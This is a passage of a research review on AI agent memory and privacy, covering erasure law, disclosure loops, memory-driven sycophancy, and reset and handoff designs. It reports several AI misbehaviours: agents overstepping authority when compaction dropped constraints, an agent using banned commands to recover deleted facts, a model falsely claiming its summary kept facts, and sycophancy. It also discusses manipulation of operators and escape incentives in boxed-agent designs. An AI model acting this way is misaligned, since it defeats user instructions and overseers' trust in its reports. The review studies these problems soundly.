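Neither article mentions summaries, but personal data remains personal data when a model rewrites it, so a line about the grant applicant's migraines is covered in a summary just as it is in the original message. Inferences are covered too, and embeddings probably are, since much of the original text can be recovered from them, as Ameur and colleagues point out. An organization that erases a message under Article 17 but keeps a summary with the same detail has not fully erased the data.

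The right to erasure has limits. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the board of European data protection authorities, lists six grounds for erasure. For example, the organization may no longer need the data, or the person may have withdrawn consent and the organization has no other legal basis for using the data. There are also five exceptions, including a legal duty to keep the data. Organizations normally have a month to respond to a request and can extend this by two months in some cases, so a detail that remains after 48 hours does not prove a violation.

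Erasing copies is also a problem for organizations that don't use AI. In the EDPB's review, which drew on responses from 764 organizations, half of the participating authorities raised concerns about personal data in backups. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup isn't always advisable, but in that case it expects the organization to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup. An agent's memory needs the same precaution, or an old summary could bring back a fact the user had erased.

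The EDPB also recommends that organizations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. That would be hard for a developer whose agent uses OpenAI's encrypted compaction items, which the developer can't read. The review found that some organizations only masked part of the data, which doesn't count as deletion. Similarly, removing a user's name from a summary isn't enough if the summary remains attached to their account, because it still describes them.

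In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, which says that an agent's memory must be designed from the start to let people access, correct and erase their data. The memory should also hold only what the agent needs, a limit that covers information from which someone could infer a profile. The guidance treats activity logs as a "shadow memory" that can also hold personal data. *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, says that access requests may also cover the prompts people type. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* adds that the AEPD wants separate memories for different users and purposes, with strict limits on how long each lasts.

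The AEPD wrote this guidance for organizations that use agents in their own work and excluded home use. The guidance therefore doesn't cover cases where someone runs OpenClaw privately and the agent keeps notes about their relatives.

Article 17 covers the person's data, which isn't necessarily everything a model wrote after reading it. Rewriting a summary to leave out the migraines might therefore be enough, although Linera would make the entire summary unreadable. Linera's stricter method makes it easier to show that nothing remains, but rewriting keeps more of what the user still wants the assistant to know.

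### Answers to the five questions

These answers concern the five assistants in the audit.

1. Who wrote the record? The assistants did. In the ordinary conversations, nobody asked them to remember anything.

2. Is it about the person or the task? The audit looked only for personal attributes, so it can't show how much the assistants recorded about tasks. The attributes they kept were detailed enough to form a profile.

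3. How long does it last? It lasted beyond the chats, and in some cases for at least 48 hours after the user had deleted everything.

4. Does it change later answers? It clearly affects answers to questions about the user. The audit didn't compare ordinary answers with and without memory.

5. Can the person read and erase it? Only partly. Claude's memory page showed as much as specific questions revealed after ordinary conversations, but Copilot's and Gemini's showed nothing. Deletion reduced what every assistant revealed, though none passed every test with nothing left.

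## How remembered facts change later conversations

The audit of five assistants largely left open the fourth question, whether a stored record changes conversations about other things. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test this by comparing conversations with and without such a record. Memory made the replies more useful, but users also revealed more about themselves, and some models became more likely to take the user's side.

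### Eighty conversations with the same agent

In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play 300 users who each brought 80 everyday requests to a support agent, one per session. Each user had 24 personal attributes, such as age, income and citizenship, copied from one respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. Four other models played the agent in separate runs.

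After each session, the agent's model wrote a summary and added it to a growing record. The program showed the agent the whole record during the next conversation if memory was on, and kept the record but hid it from the agent if memory was off. Every fifth session, the model read the full record and guessed all 24 attributes. Both settings used the same requests and the same kind of record, so any difference in the guesses had to come from how memory changed the conversations.

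By session 80, the models guessed about 59% of the attributes correctly with memory on and 53% with it off. The score gives less weight to overlapping attributes, such as personal and household income. The gap ranged from 5 to 8 points across models, so the record would have revealed most of the same information without memory. But the gap generally grew with the number of sessions, and many people use an assistant far more than 80 times.

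### How the loop works

Kaneko and colleagues attribute the gap to a loop with three links:

1. A fact or hint in the record appears in a later reply.
2. The user confirms it, corrects it, declines to discuss it or lets it pass.
3. The summary of that session records the exchange, which can then shape another reply.

In one simulation, a user mentioned changing shifts. In a later session, the agent assumed the user worked shifts. The user confirmed this and added a detail, which went into the next summary.

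The evidence for the first link is strong. With memory on, 38% of replies mentioned something the agent could know only from earlier sessions. Users' opening messages revealed the exact value of an attribute about equally often with and without memory (21.2% and 20.5%). In later messages, after the agent had replied, users revealed it more often with memory (18.5%) than without (12.1%).

To test the second link, the researchers removed the mentions from individual replies and regenerated the user's next message. The share of messages that stated or confirmed an attribute fell from 20.3% to 16.8%. It was 15.9% when the replies were written without any memory, so the mentions accounted for about four-fifths of the effect.

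In a longer test of the whole loop, an editing model removed every mention of a random group of attributes from the agent's replies for ten sessions. Users revealed 37 new values per 1,000 attributes in that group, compared with 58 in an unedited group. This is a reduction of 21 per 1,000, but it should have been about 9 if each mention affected only the user's next message. Removing a mention therefore also seems to prevent later ones.

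The evidence for the third link comes from labelling instead of a separate experiment. A model identified what each summary recorded and where that information came from, and human annotators confirmed all the links in 88% of 150 sampled passes through the loop. The summaries were supposed to contain only what the user had said, but some also included the agent's guesses that the user hadn't challenged.

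Wrong guesses can be hard to remove. About 3% of replies carried forward a wrong value from an earlier session. Users corrected 31% of these errors, but the model still predicted 33% of the wrong values at the next check.

Declining to answer may also reveal what a user is withholding. In runs where simulated users were told not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 21% of the time, compared with 7% for insured users. After a refusal, the model's guesses shifted towards "not covered", which made them more accurate for uninsured users and less accurate for insured ones. However, Claude decided when the simulated users refused, and real people may refuse for other reasons.

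### Eight people, eight attributes

Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, who each had 30 sessions about their own lives. The agent's memory switched on or off every five sessions. Participants knew that it would vary but not when. The researchers tracked eight attributes that they had asked participants not to state directly: age, sex, location, place of birth, income, education, occupation and marital status.

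The table combines the results for all eight people, who each had 15 sessions with memory on and 15 with it off.

| | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes the model first guessed correctly | 31 | 7 |
| Times the agent mentioned an attribute | 214 | 54 |
| Mentions the user confirmed | 11% | 10% |
| Mentions the user corrected | 5% | 6% |
| Mentions the user declined to discuss | 4% | 4% |
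| Mentions the user left uncorrected | 80% | 80% |

With memory on, the agent mentioned the attributes about four times as often, but people reacted to each mention in almost the same way. Memory seems to have worked by giving people more occasions to reveal something. There were about 24 confirmations with memory on (11% of 214), compared with about five with it off.

For all eight participants, the model guessed more attributes for the first time with memory on than with it off. Session order doesn't explain this, since the four who started with memory off had 15 first guesses with it on and 3 with it off. The model also correctly guessed at least one attribute that the participant didn't remember stating for seven of the eight.

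A pilot this small can show the direction of an effect but not its size. When a user left a mention uncorrected, the mention may have been right or irrelevant. The user may also have disagreed with it but said nothing, because participants had been asked not to state the facts a correction would contain. The researchers didn't repeat the ten-session editing test with people, so the evidence that the loop reinforces itself comes only from simulations.

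### What users get in return

With memory, the simulated users had less to explain. Their sessions averaged 4.8 turns instead of 5.3, and they typed about 13% fewer words. They still revealed more, perhaps because confirming a fact takes fewer words than explaining it.

With memory on, the average helpfulness of the two open-weight models' replies also rose, from 3.1 to 4.2 out of 5. Coherence, which measured how well a reply built on earlier sessions, rose from 3.2 to 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 gave these ratings, which matched human ratings only moderately well.

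Most of this benefit doesn't depend on the agent mentioning personal facts. Kaneko and colleagues told the agent not to state, assume or ask about users' attributes unless the user raised them. The share of replies mentioning an attribute fell from 54% to 12%, and correct guesses fell from 58% to 53%, the same as without memory. Helpfulness didn't fall, and coherence was still 4.2. Removing personal details from users' messages reduced correct guesses further, to 49%, but also reduced coherence to 3.3.

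The instruction limits what users go on to reveal, but anything already in the record stays there.

### Whether memory makes a model more agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or honest advice. Jain, Park and colleagues studied it using real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). For two weeks, 38 US students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, each in one continuous conversation that averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens.

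The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile condensed from that conversation.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the full conversation | Change with a memory profile |
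|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect on agreeableness than the conversation it came from. But each profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may have caused part of the increase. Unrelated synthetic conversations also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, so knowledge about the user can't be the whole explanation.

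The effect on political explanations was narrower. When a model could infer the student's views very accurately, its explanations moved closer to them by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but having the conversation in context was not enough by itself.

The details a memory system omits may affect later answers as much as those it keeps. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user defended a mistaken belief. They later asked the model a related question and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full chat and 41.2% with Mem0, a service that extracts short facts from conversations. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

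Mem0 mostly extracted the user's statements and dropped the assistant's objections. When Bensal and colleagues replaced its entries with prose summaries of what both the user and the assistant had said, the rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. The summaries were about as short as the extracted facts and worked slightly better for answering questions about past conversations, so brevity alone wasn't the problem.

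Keeping the full text can also lead to errors. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions after conversations in which the user had made a misleading remark. With the full conversation in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 74% to 62%, and none of the seven memory systems they tested restored it to 74%. A reminder to use memory cautiously helped when memory conflicted with evidence, but it made the model worse at using preferences that did apply.

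*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates, with the median model giving a sycophantic answer in about 97% of cases. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that would cause failures, and they counted one bad answer in three attempts as a failure, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use. They also tested a possible remedy, which was to show the model only memories closely related to the question. This cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

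### Facts about a user and agreements with a user

A record can contain facts about a person, such as "dislikes sales pitches", and agreements with that person, such as "decline sales pitches without asking". The fact alone doesn't give the agent permission to decline pitches without asking. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could distinguish the two.

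One test used 160 scenarios, each set in a history of 18 sessions over several months. In one scenario, the agent offers to decline future sales pitches without asking. The user accepts in one version and changes the subject in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. An agent scored a point only if it got both versions right, so one that always acted or always asked would score zero.

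Agents kept track of facts much better than agreements. With Qwen3.8-Flash as the agent's model, the memory system MemOS scored 75% on a standard test of keeping facts up to date but 11% on a test of telling accepted proposals from ignored ones. Another system, LangMem, scored 75% on a test of changing preferences and 23% on the proposal test. The proposal test is stricter because it requires two correct actions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But agents also did badly on the proposal test when they could see the entire history, scoring 14% with Qwen and 7% with DeepSeek-Flash.

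Labelling each proposal as accepted or not accepted helped considerably. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-Flash scored 7% when it received only the text of the proposals and 73% when it also received their labels.

Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, OpenJarvis and Hermes Agent. When these agents stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86–100% of cases. This made the assistant's own suggestion look like the user's instruction, much as a user's silence could cause a guess to be treated as fact in the disclosure loop.

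A user's silence is hard to interpret because people often accept suggestions without saying so. In a collection of real chats, users didn't take up 24% of assistants' proposals and accepted another 41% only implicitly. The researchers had the software keep a separate list of who proposed what, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and check that list before any consequential action. With LangMem and Qwen, this raised the score from 21% to 51% and cut unauthorized actions from 44% to 8%.

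### From separate sessions to one long session

These experiments mostly concern memory carried between sessions, and none involved compacting a conversation in progress. There are still good reasons to expect some of the results to apply to a running summary.

The disclosure loop requires only that an old fact be in the context when the agent replies, and a running summary is always in the context. When Kaneko and colleagues tried other kinds of memory, the gap was smallest for one that retrieved only the five most relevant summaries at each turn, so having more of the history in the context seems to strengthen the effect.

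Compaction wouldn't start the loop in a long session, because the agent can already mention anything the user said earlier. It would affect which facts stay in the loop after the original messages are gone. The simulations used a prompt to summarize what users had said about themselves, and the program never rewrote old summaries. A coding agent's summary is mainly about the task and loses details each time it is rewritten, so the loop should be weaker in coding agents. An always-on personal assistant is closer to the simulated agent, because it handles many different requests from one person.

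The best guide to agreeableness is the comparison between a full conversation and a condensed version of it. Jain and colleagues built their profiles by processing one long conversation in chunks of 5,000 tokens, much as an agent updates a running summary. But those profiles described the user, whereas a compaction summary also records the work. Bensal and colleagues tested prose summaries, which are more like ordinary compaction and had a smaller effect. However, they expect their method to get worse over long histories because it has no way to reconcile new claims with old ones.

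The confusion over agreements seems most likely to carry over. It occurred even when the full history was available, and a summary can also make it unclear who said what, as Claude's summary of the Python chat did.

Researchers could directly test how remembered facts change later conversations by continuing each of a set of long conversations from the full text, from an ordinary running summary, and from a summary with the personal details removed. They could then record what the user went on to reveal, and count how often the agent mentioned personal facts and how often it acted on a proposal the user had never accepted.

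### Answers to the five questions

These answers concern the memory in the disclosure study.

1. Who wrote the record? The support agent's model did, after every session.

2. Is it about the person or the task? It covers both, because the prompt asked for what users had said about themselves and what they wanted.

3. How long does it last? It lasted for all 80 sessions, and nothing was dropped from it.

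4. Does it change later answers? Yes. It also changed what users said next, which then became part of the record.

5. Can the person read and erase it? The study gave users no page for viewing or deleting entries. They could object during a conversation, but correcting a wrong fact usually meant supplying the right one.

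## Designs that rely on forgetting the user between episodes

An assistant that kept nothing between episodes would have no old facts to bring up, so the disclosure loop in the previous section couldn't continue across episodes. Some AI safety researchers also want to limit what AI systems know about people because that knowledge could make a powerful system harder to check.

### The case for AI without models of people

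In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged caution about building artificial general intelligence (AGI) that models people. They used "human model" to mean anything a system learns about how people think, behave or judge, especially what they are likely to approve of.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is that human models make a system's work harder to audit. Suppose a city tests an AGI by having it design a transit network, and people check whether the design looks good. A design that looks good probably is good if the system knows nothing about people, but a system that has learned what people approve of may have found a design that wins approval without working well. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, and whose score becomes a worse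 measure of what they know as they get better at passing tests.

Human models could also make bugs more dangerous. If a programming mistake reversed the goal of a system built to satisfy human preferences, the system would pursue what people least want. The same mistake in a puzzle solver would do much less harm. A good model of human psychology would also help a faulty system manipulate its operators. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a very detailed model of a person might have experiences that matter morally.

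They acknowledge that avoiding human models has costs. Knowledge of what people want helps a system do useful things, and explicit instructions usually leave out something people care about. For some tasks, modelling people may be the best way to do well.

Garrabrant and Shah (2021) returned to the question in a recorded conversation, where Garrabrant now gave a different main reason. Overseers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but Garrabrant saw little hope of distinguishing legitimate thinking about people from attempts to manipulate them. A ban on all modelling of people would be easier to enforce.

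Shah, a DeepMind researcher, agreed that such systems are harder to oversee but was more optimistic about managing the difficulty. Shah argued that a system always needs some information about human preferences to do anything people like. Keeping a system ignorant of people might also stop being protective as systems become more capable, because a far more intelligent system with its own goals could quickly learn about people by itself. Garrabrant accepted that the approach would only postpone the problem.

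Garrabrant also pointed out that some safety methods have people grade a system's reasoning as well as its answers, which teaches the system about the graders. This made Shah slightly more interested in avoiding human models, but Shah still thought training with human feedback was far more likely to work.

Forgetting a user between episodes can't produce the kind of system Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind. Today's assistants are trained on human writing, so they start with a lot of information about people in general. A reset can remove only what an assistant has learned about one user. The assistant might still be able to persuade people, but without information about what has worked on this user before.

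### An agent in a sealed room

The boxed myopic agent is a theoretical design in which episodes limit what an AI tries to achieve. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, wanted an agent that could learn any task without seeking power over the outside world. The design would need far too much computation to build, but its rules are precise:

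1. A human operator enters a sealed room with the computer and starts an episode, which locks the door.
2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, with a time limit on the whole episode.
4. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.
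5. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

The agent chooses its actions to maximize

expected reward from the current step to the last step of this episode.

Suppose the agent considers persuading the operator to copy it onto an outside computer. The operator can't do this until the door opens, and by then the episode's rewards are final, so the plan can't increase the total reward the agent is trying to maximize.

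This argument works only if the agent has learned that outside events don't affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that it will probably learn this eventually, given a strong enough penalty on models of the world that use a lot of memory. They assume that an accurate model in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than one that leaves those events out.

### What the boxed agent remembers

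The end of an episode resets the agent's reward but not its knowledge. In the paper's mathematics, the two cover different periods:

rewards that count in episode *i* = those from episode *i*

evidence the agent learns from = all earlier episodes, plus episode *i* so far.

Before each episode, the agent selects the model of the world that best fits its prior beliefs and everything it has seen in earlier episodes. When it expects to learn enough from doing so, it lets a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode, and it learns from these episodes how the mentor would act in different situations. The proof that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor depends on this learning accumulating, so wiping the agent's memory between episodes would undermine it.

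*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) keeps this learning rule and adds a variant that tries to make the operator better at predicting real events. Knowing how the operator forms beliefs would presumably help with that.

The boxed agent therefore does not forget its user between episodes. It could learn over a thousand episodes what convinces one operator, and this knowledge would be useful to it because it earns reward for solutions that seem right to the operator. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix such deception by trial and error, because the agent gains nothing from causing harm outside the room. But this does not solve Kumar and Garrabrant's auditing problem.

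A designer can limit an agent's goals to the current conversation, erase its memory of the user between conversations, or do both. An agent with only the limit on goals may have detailed information about its user, but it doesn't plan beyond the current conversation. An agent with only the memory reset starts each conversation with no information about the user. If its goals extend to later conversations, it has an incentive to store notes where the reset won't erase them.

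### How compaction weakens a reset

A design that relies on resets to limit what an agent knows about the user fails if the run never ends. Developers may have good reasons to remove the resets, as Anthropic did in a system for building whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it thought it was nearing its context limit, and compaction alone didn't solve this. Anthropic therefore cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a structured note about the state of the work, called a handoff (InfoQ, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have the problem, so Anthropic dropped the resets and let the agents run in one continuous session with automatic compaction.

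The resets were there to improve performance, and nobody had promised users that the agent would forget anything. Any privacy benefit was a side effect that could disappear if a better model made the resets unnecessary.

An endless run can also weaken the limit on which rewards an agent pursues. The boxed agent stops counting rewards when the door opens, but compaction sets no such cutoff. CompactionRL, the training method described earlier, used a single reward for the work before and after every compaction.

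A reset is also incomplete if a summary passes through it. The prompt that Jiang and colleagues use for compaction asks for a "handoff summary for another agent". It should include progress, next steps and "Important context, constraints, or observations". The next agent is nominally new, but it begins with whatever its predecessor thought important. If there is no other route for information,

what the new run can know about the past ≤ what fits in the handoff.

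After a complete reset, no information about the user carries over to the new run. With a handoff, what carries over depends on the handoff's format and size.

### One handoff written three ways

Suppose the grant applicant from earlier sections asks an assistant to plan a trip, and the assistant has to hand the job to a fresh agent. The details are invented. A free-prose handoff might read:

> The user is a painter who divorced last year. They are planning four days in Lisbon with their nine-year-old daughter, who uses a wheelchair. Money is tight, so the budget is €1,200. Early starts give the user migraines, so I ruled out flights before 10 a.m. They seem to be an anxious person, so be reassuring. They prefer short messages. I have shortlisted two hotels with step-free access. Book nothing until the user approves it. Next, compare flights.

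The second version has only fixed task fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Four days in Lisbon, 12–15 March |
| Travellers | One adult, one child |
| Budget | €1,200 |
| Requirements | Step-free access; flights after 10 a.m. |
| Done | Two hotels shortlisted |
| Next | Compare flights |

The third version has the same fields plus a short list of instructions:

| Instruction | Expires |
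|---|---|
| Book nothing without the user's approval. | When the agent loses access to the booking tool |
| Keep messages short. | 15 March |

For this count, a personal fact is anything about the user or their family that would still be informative if they cancelled the trip.

| Version | Personal facts stated | Further facts easily inferred | Booking rule kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 8 | 0 | Yes |
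| Fixed fields | 0 | 2 | No |
| Fixed fields and expiring instructions | 1 | 2 | Yes |

The eight facts are the user's occupation, divorce, daughter, money worries, migraines, apparent anxiety and taste for short messages, plus the daughter's wheelchair. The fixed fields don't state any of these, but they suggest that the user has a child and that one of the travellers has limited mobility. They also omit the booking rule, so the next agent could spend the user's money without asking. The third version restores the rule, with one mild preference as the tradeoff.

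A real model might write a more discreet paragraph or put more into the fields. The example shows what each format allows, not how often a model would do it.

### Testing the four limits

Ending the run and wiping all its state is the strongest limit. The next agent would know nothing about the user except what was in the new request, so the user would have to explain the trip again, probably including the wheelchair. A complete wipe would have to cover the summary, logs, the agent's own files, search indexes and the derived copies discussed in an earlier section. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) describes a coding agent that searched the session logs on disk and recovered all ten facts its summaries had lost. Even a complete wipe couldn't remove facts from the user's inbox or calendar, which the next agent might read.

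A cap on the summary's length limits how much information passes through but not what kind. All eight personal facts fit in 18 words: "Painter, divorced last year, anxious, short of money, gets migraines; nine-year-old daughter uses a wheelchair; likes short messages." A cap tight enough to exclude them would leave almost no room for details of the trip.

In a test by Zahn and Chana, Claude compressed 2,000 pharmacology facts into about 3,000 characters, then correctly answered questions about 8 of 20 facts chosen at random. If the summary had kept 40% of all the facts, it would have had fewer than four characters for each. Claude may have worked out the answers from general patterns in the summary, or already known some of them.

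Fixed task fields control more directly what kind of information a summary keeps. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen and whose summaries have fields for goals, constraints, supported facts, decisions, completed and failed work, current state, open items and references to files. Before the model summarizes the history, the software also filters out details that soon go stale, such as screen coordinates. A similar filter could remove personal details, although software can recognize a coordinate much more easily than a hint about someone's divorce.

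Any field that accepts free text can retain personal details. "User is divorced" could easily end up under "supported facts". Fields that accept only a date, an amount or a choice from a list leave less room for such details, but many tasks need some prose. Quoting constraints exactly, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends, prevents distortion but can include the user's reason for a constraint, such as migraines. The software could instead quote only the instruction and let the user confirm the shortened version.

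The fourth limit keeps instructions in a separate list, much like the constraint extractor by Wang and colleagues, but gives each one an expiry date so that a preference for one job doesn't become a permanent trait. According to *AMV-L* (2026), a paper on managing agent memory, most agent frameworks already delete stored items at a set age, however useful they are. The system should delete expired instructions, since hiding them from the agent would leave them in the user's record.

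Setting a restriction to expire on a fixed date is risky. If "book nothing without approval" expired on Tuesday while the agent still had access to the booking tool, the agent would gain a permission nobody had given it. Permissions can safely expire on a fixed date, but a restriction should last at least as long as the access it restricts.

The four limits work better together. Fixed fields and a length cap leave little room for a description of the user, the separate list keeps the rules, and a wipe at the end of the job removes both.

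### Objections and replies

One objection is that the task itself reveals information about the user. Kumar and Garrabrant note of their own proposal that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. A request for step-free hotels reveals more, and a request for help with a custody dispute or a diagnosis may reveal almost everything sensitive about the situation. The task requires these facts, so no choice of fields can remove them.

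The limits can keep information from separate jobs apart. The Lisbon agent would have the information about step-free access and the grant agent would have the information about income, but neither would have both. This protects users with many unrelated tasks much better than users who discuss one illness with an assistant every day. The protection also fails if the provider links the separate records through the user's account.

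*You don't need long context* (2026) points out that forgetting also makes an agent less useful, because it has to obtain lost information again. In the nine pilot runs of one of Saha's coding experiments, agents reread material 61 times, and in 24 of those cases they had already read it before a compaction. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) argues that users lose trust in an agent that forgets important preferences, while an agent that never forgets puts their privacy at risk.

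Users could avoid some repetition by keeping a short file of preferences and choosing when to attach it. This is still a user profile, but the user writes it and knows what it contains. It would leave out anything the user didn't think to write down, and an assistant that learns by itself would still be more convenient.

The most serious objection is that forgetting can drop safety instructions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) gave agents legitimate tasks in which they could also overstep their authority. The agents never overstepped when they had the full context or a compacted version that kept the constraints. When compaction omitted the constraints, they overstepped in 87% of cases. The coding study described earlier found almost no difference, perhaps because its agents had less reason to break the rules.

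*Governance Decay* (2026) tested agents under four conditions: with a safety policy in the context, after that context was compacted, with no policy, and with the policy pinned outside the summary. It concludes that compaction itself removes constraints and that pinning them solves this. An agent can therefore forget the user and still keep the rules if the software stores the rules separately. A rule like "never contact my ex-husband" is harder to handle because it is both a safety instruction and a personal fact.

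An agent will sometimes delete information it should have kept, or keep information it should have deleted. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making both retention and deletion auditable, and reversible where possible. For personal data, reversibility conflicts with deletion, because the software can restore deleted data only if it has kept a copy. A short recovery period followed by permanent deletion would be a reasonable compromise.

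### Checking with planted facts

A developer can test whether an agent forgets by giving it invented facts that it couldn't guess. The developer then removes their source, has the agent do ordinary work through several compactions or resets, and checks whether the facts appear in the summaries, the files or the agent's later behaviour.

Saha's experiment shows why all three places matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a file containing ten invented facts about a software project, such as a code for a build freeze. Saha then deleted the file and had the agent audit source code through more than a hundred compactions. In a second run, software supplied the facts again after every compaction. At the end, each agent had to include the facts in a report.

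| | Facts supplied once | Facts supplied again each time |
|---|---|---|
| Compactions | 108 | 138 |
| Facts in the first summary | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Summaries with all ten facts | 2 | 53 |
| Summaries with none | 106 | 85 |
| Facts in the last summary | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Facts in the final report | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Checking only the last summary would have wrongly suggested that both agents had forgotten everything. The first agent had recovered the facts from its session logs, using commands its instructions banned, and the second had received them from the separate store. Asking the model what it kept is no more reliable. In a pilot run, it wrote a summary stating that all ten facts had been kept, but the summary contained none of them.

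Saha did one run of each kind with a small model, and the facts were about a project, not a person. Saha also counted only exact matches, which would miss a line like "avoid early flights" that was inferred from the migraines.

A memory check should also look for mix-ups between people. In an example from *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), the user mentioned once that they were loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence, and later mentioned brands that other people liked. GPT-6 Luna's running summary contained the user's brand at the 25th checkpoint but not at the 50th, although the summary had grown from 1,057 to 1,943 words. A GPT-4o-mini agent that managed its own notes eventually named LushLuxe, the college roommate's favourite, as the user's brand. A check that searched only for VelvetEssence would count this answer as forgetting, when the agent had formed a false belief about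 the user.

The developer could test behaviour by giving the agent a new task in which the fact would matter, such as choosing an appointment time for the user with migraines, and comparing the result with the one for an invented user who never mentioned migraines.

The number of planted facts also matters. If none of *n* independent facts turns up, the true survival rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

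1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

That is about 26% for ten facts and 3% for a hundred. The facts should be scattered through the conversation, because Saha's summaries always kept the whole block of ten or none of it, so the block was more like one fact than ten.

### Answers to the five questions

These answers concern the handoff with fixed fields and expiring instructions.

1. Who wrote the record? The model fills in the fields, but the developer decides which fields exist. The instructions come from the user, though software may shorten them.

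2. Is it about the person or the task? It is about the task, with a few instructions that reveal something about the person. Some tasks reveal much more.

3. How long does it last? Until the job ends or the instruction expires, provided the software then deletes it everywhere.

4. Does it change later answers? It should affect only the current job. A planted-fact check could test whether anything carries over to the next one.

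5. Can the person read and erase it? It is short enough to show on one screen, and the user could delete it line by line. The original conversation would need separate deletion.
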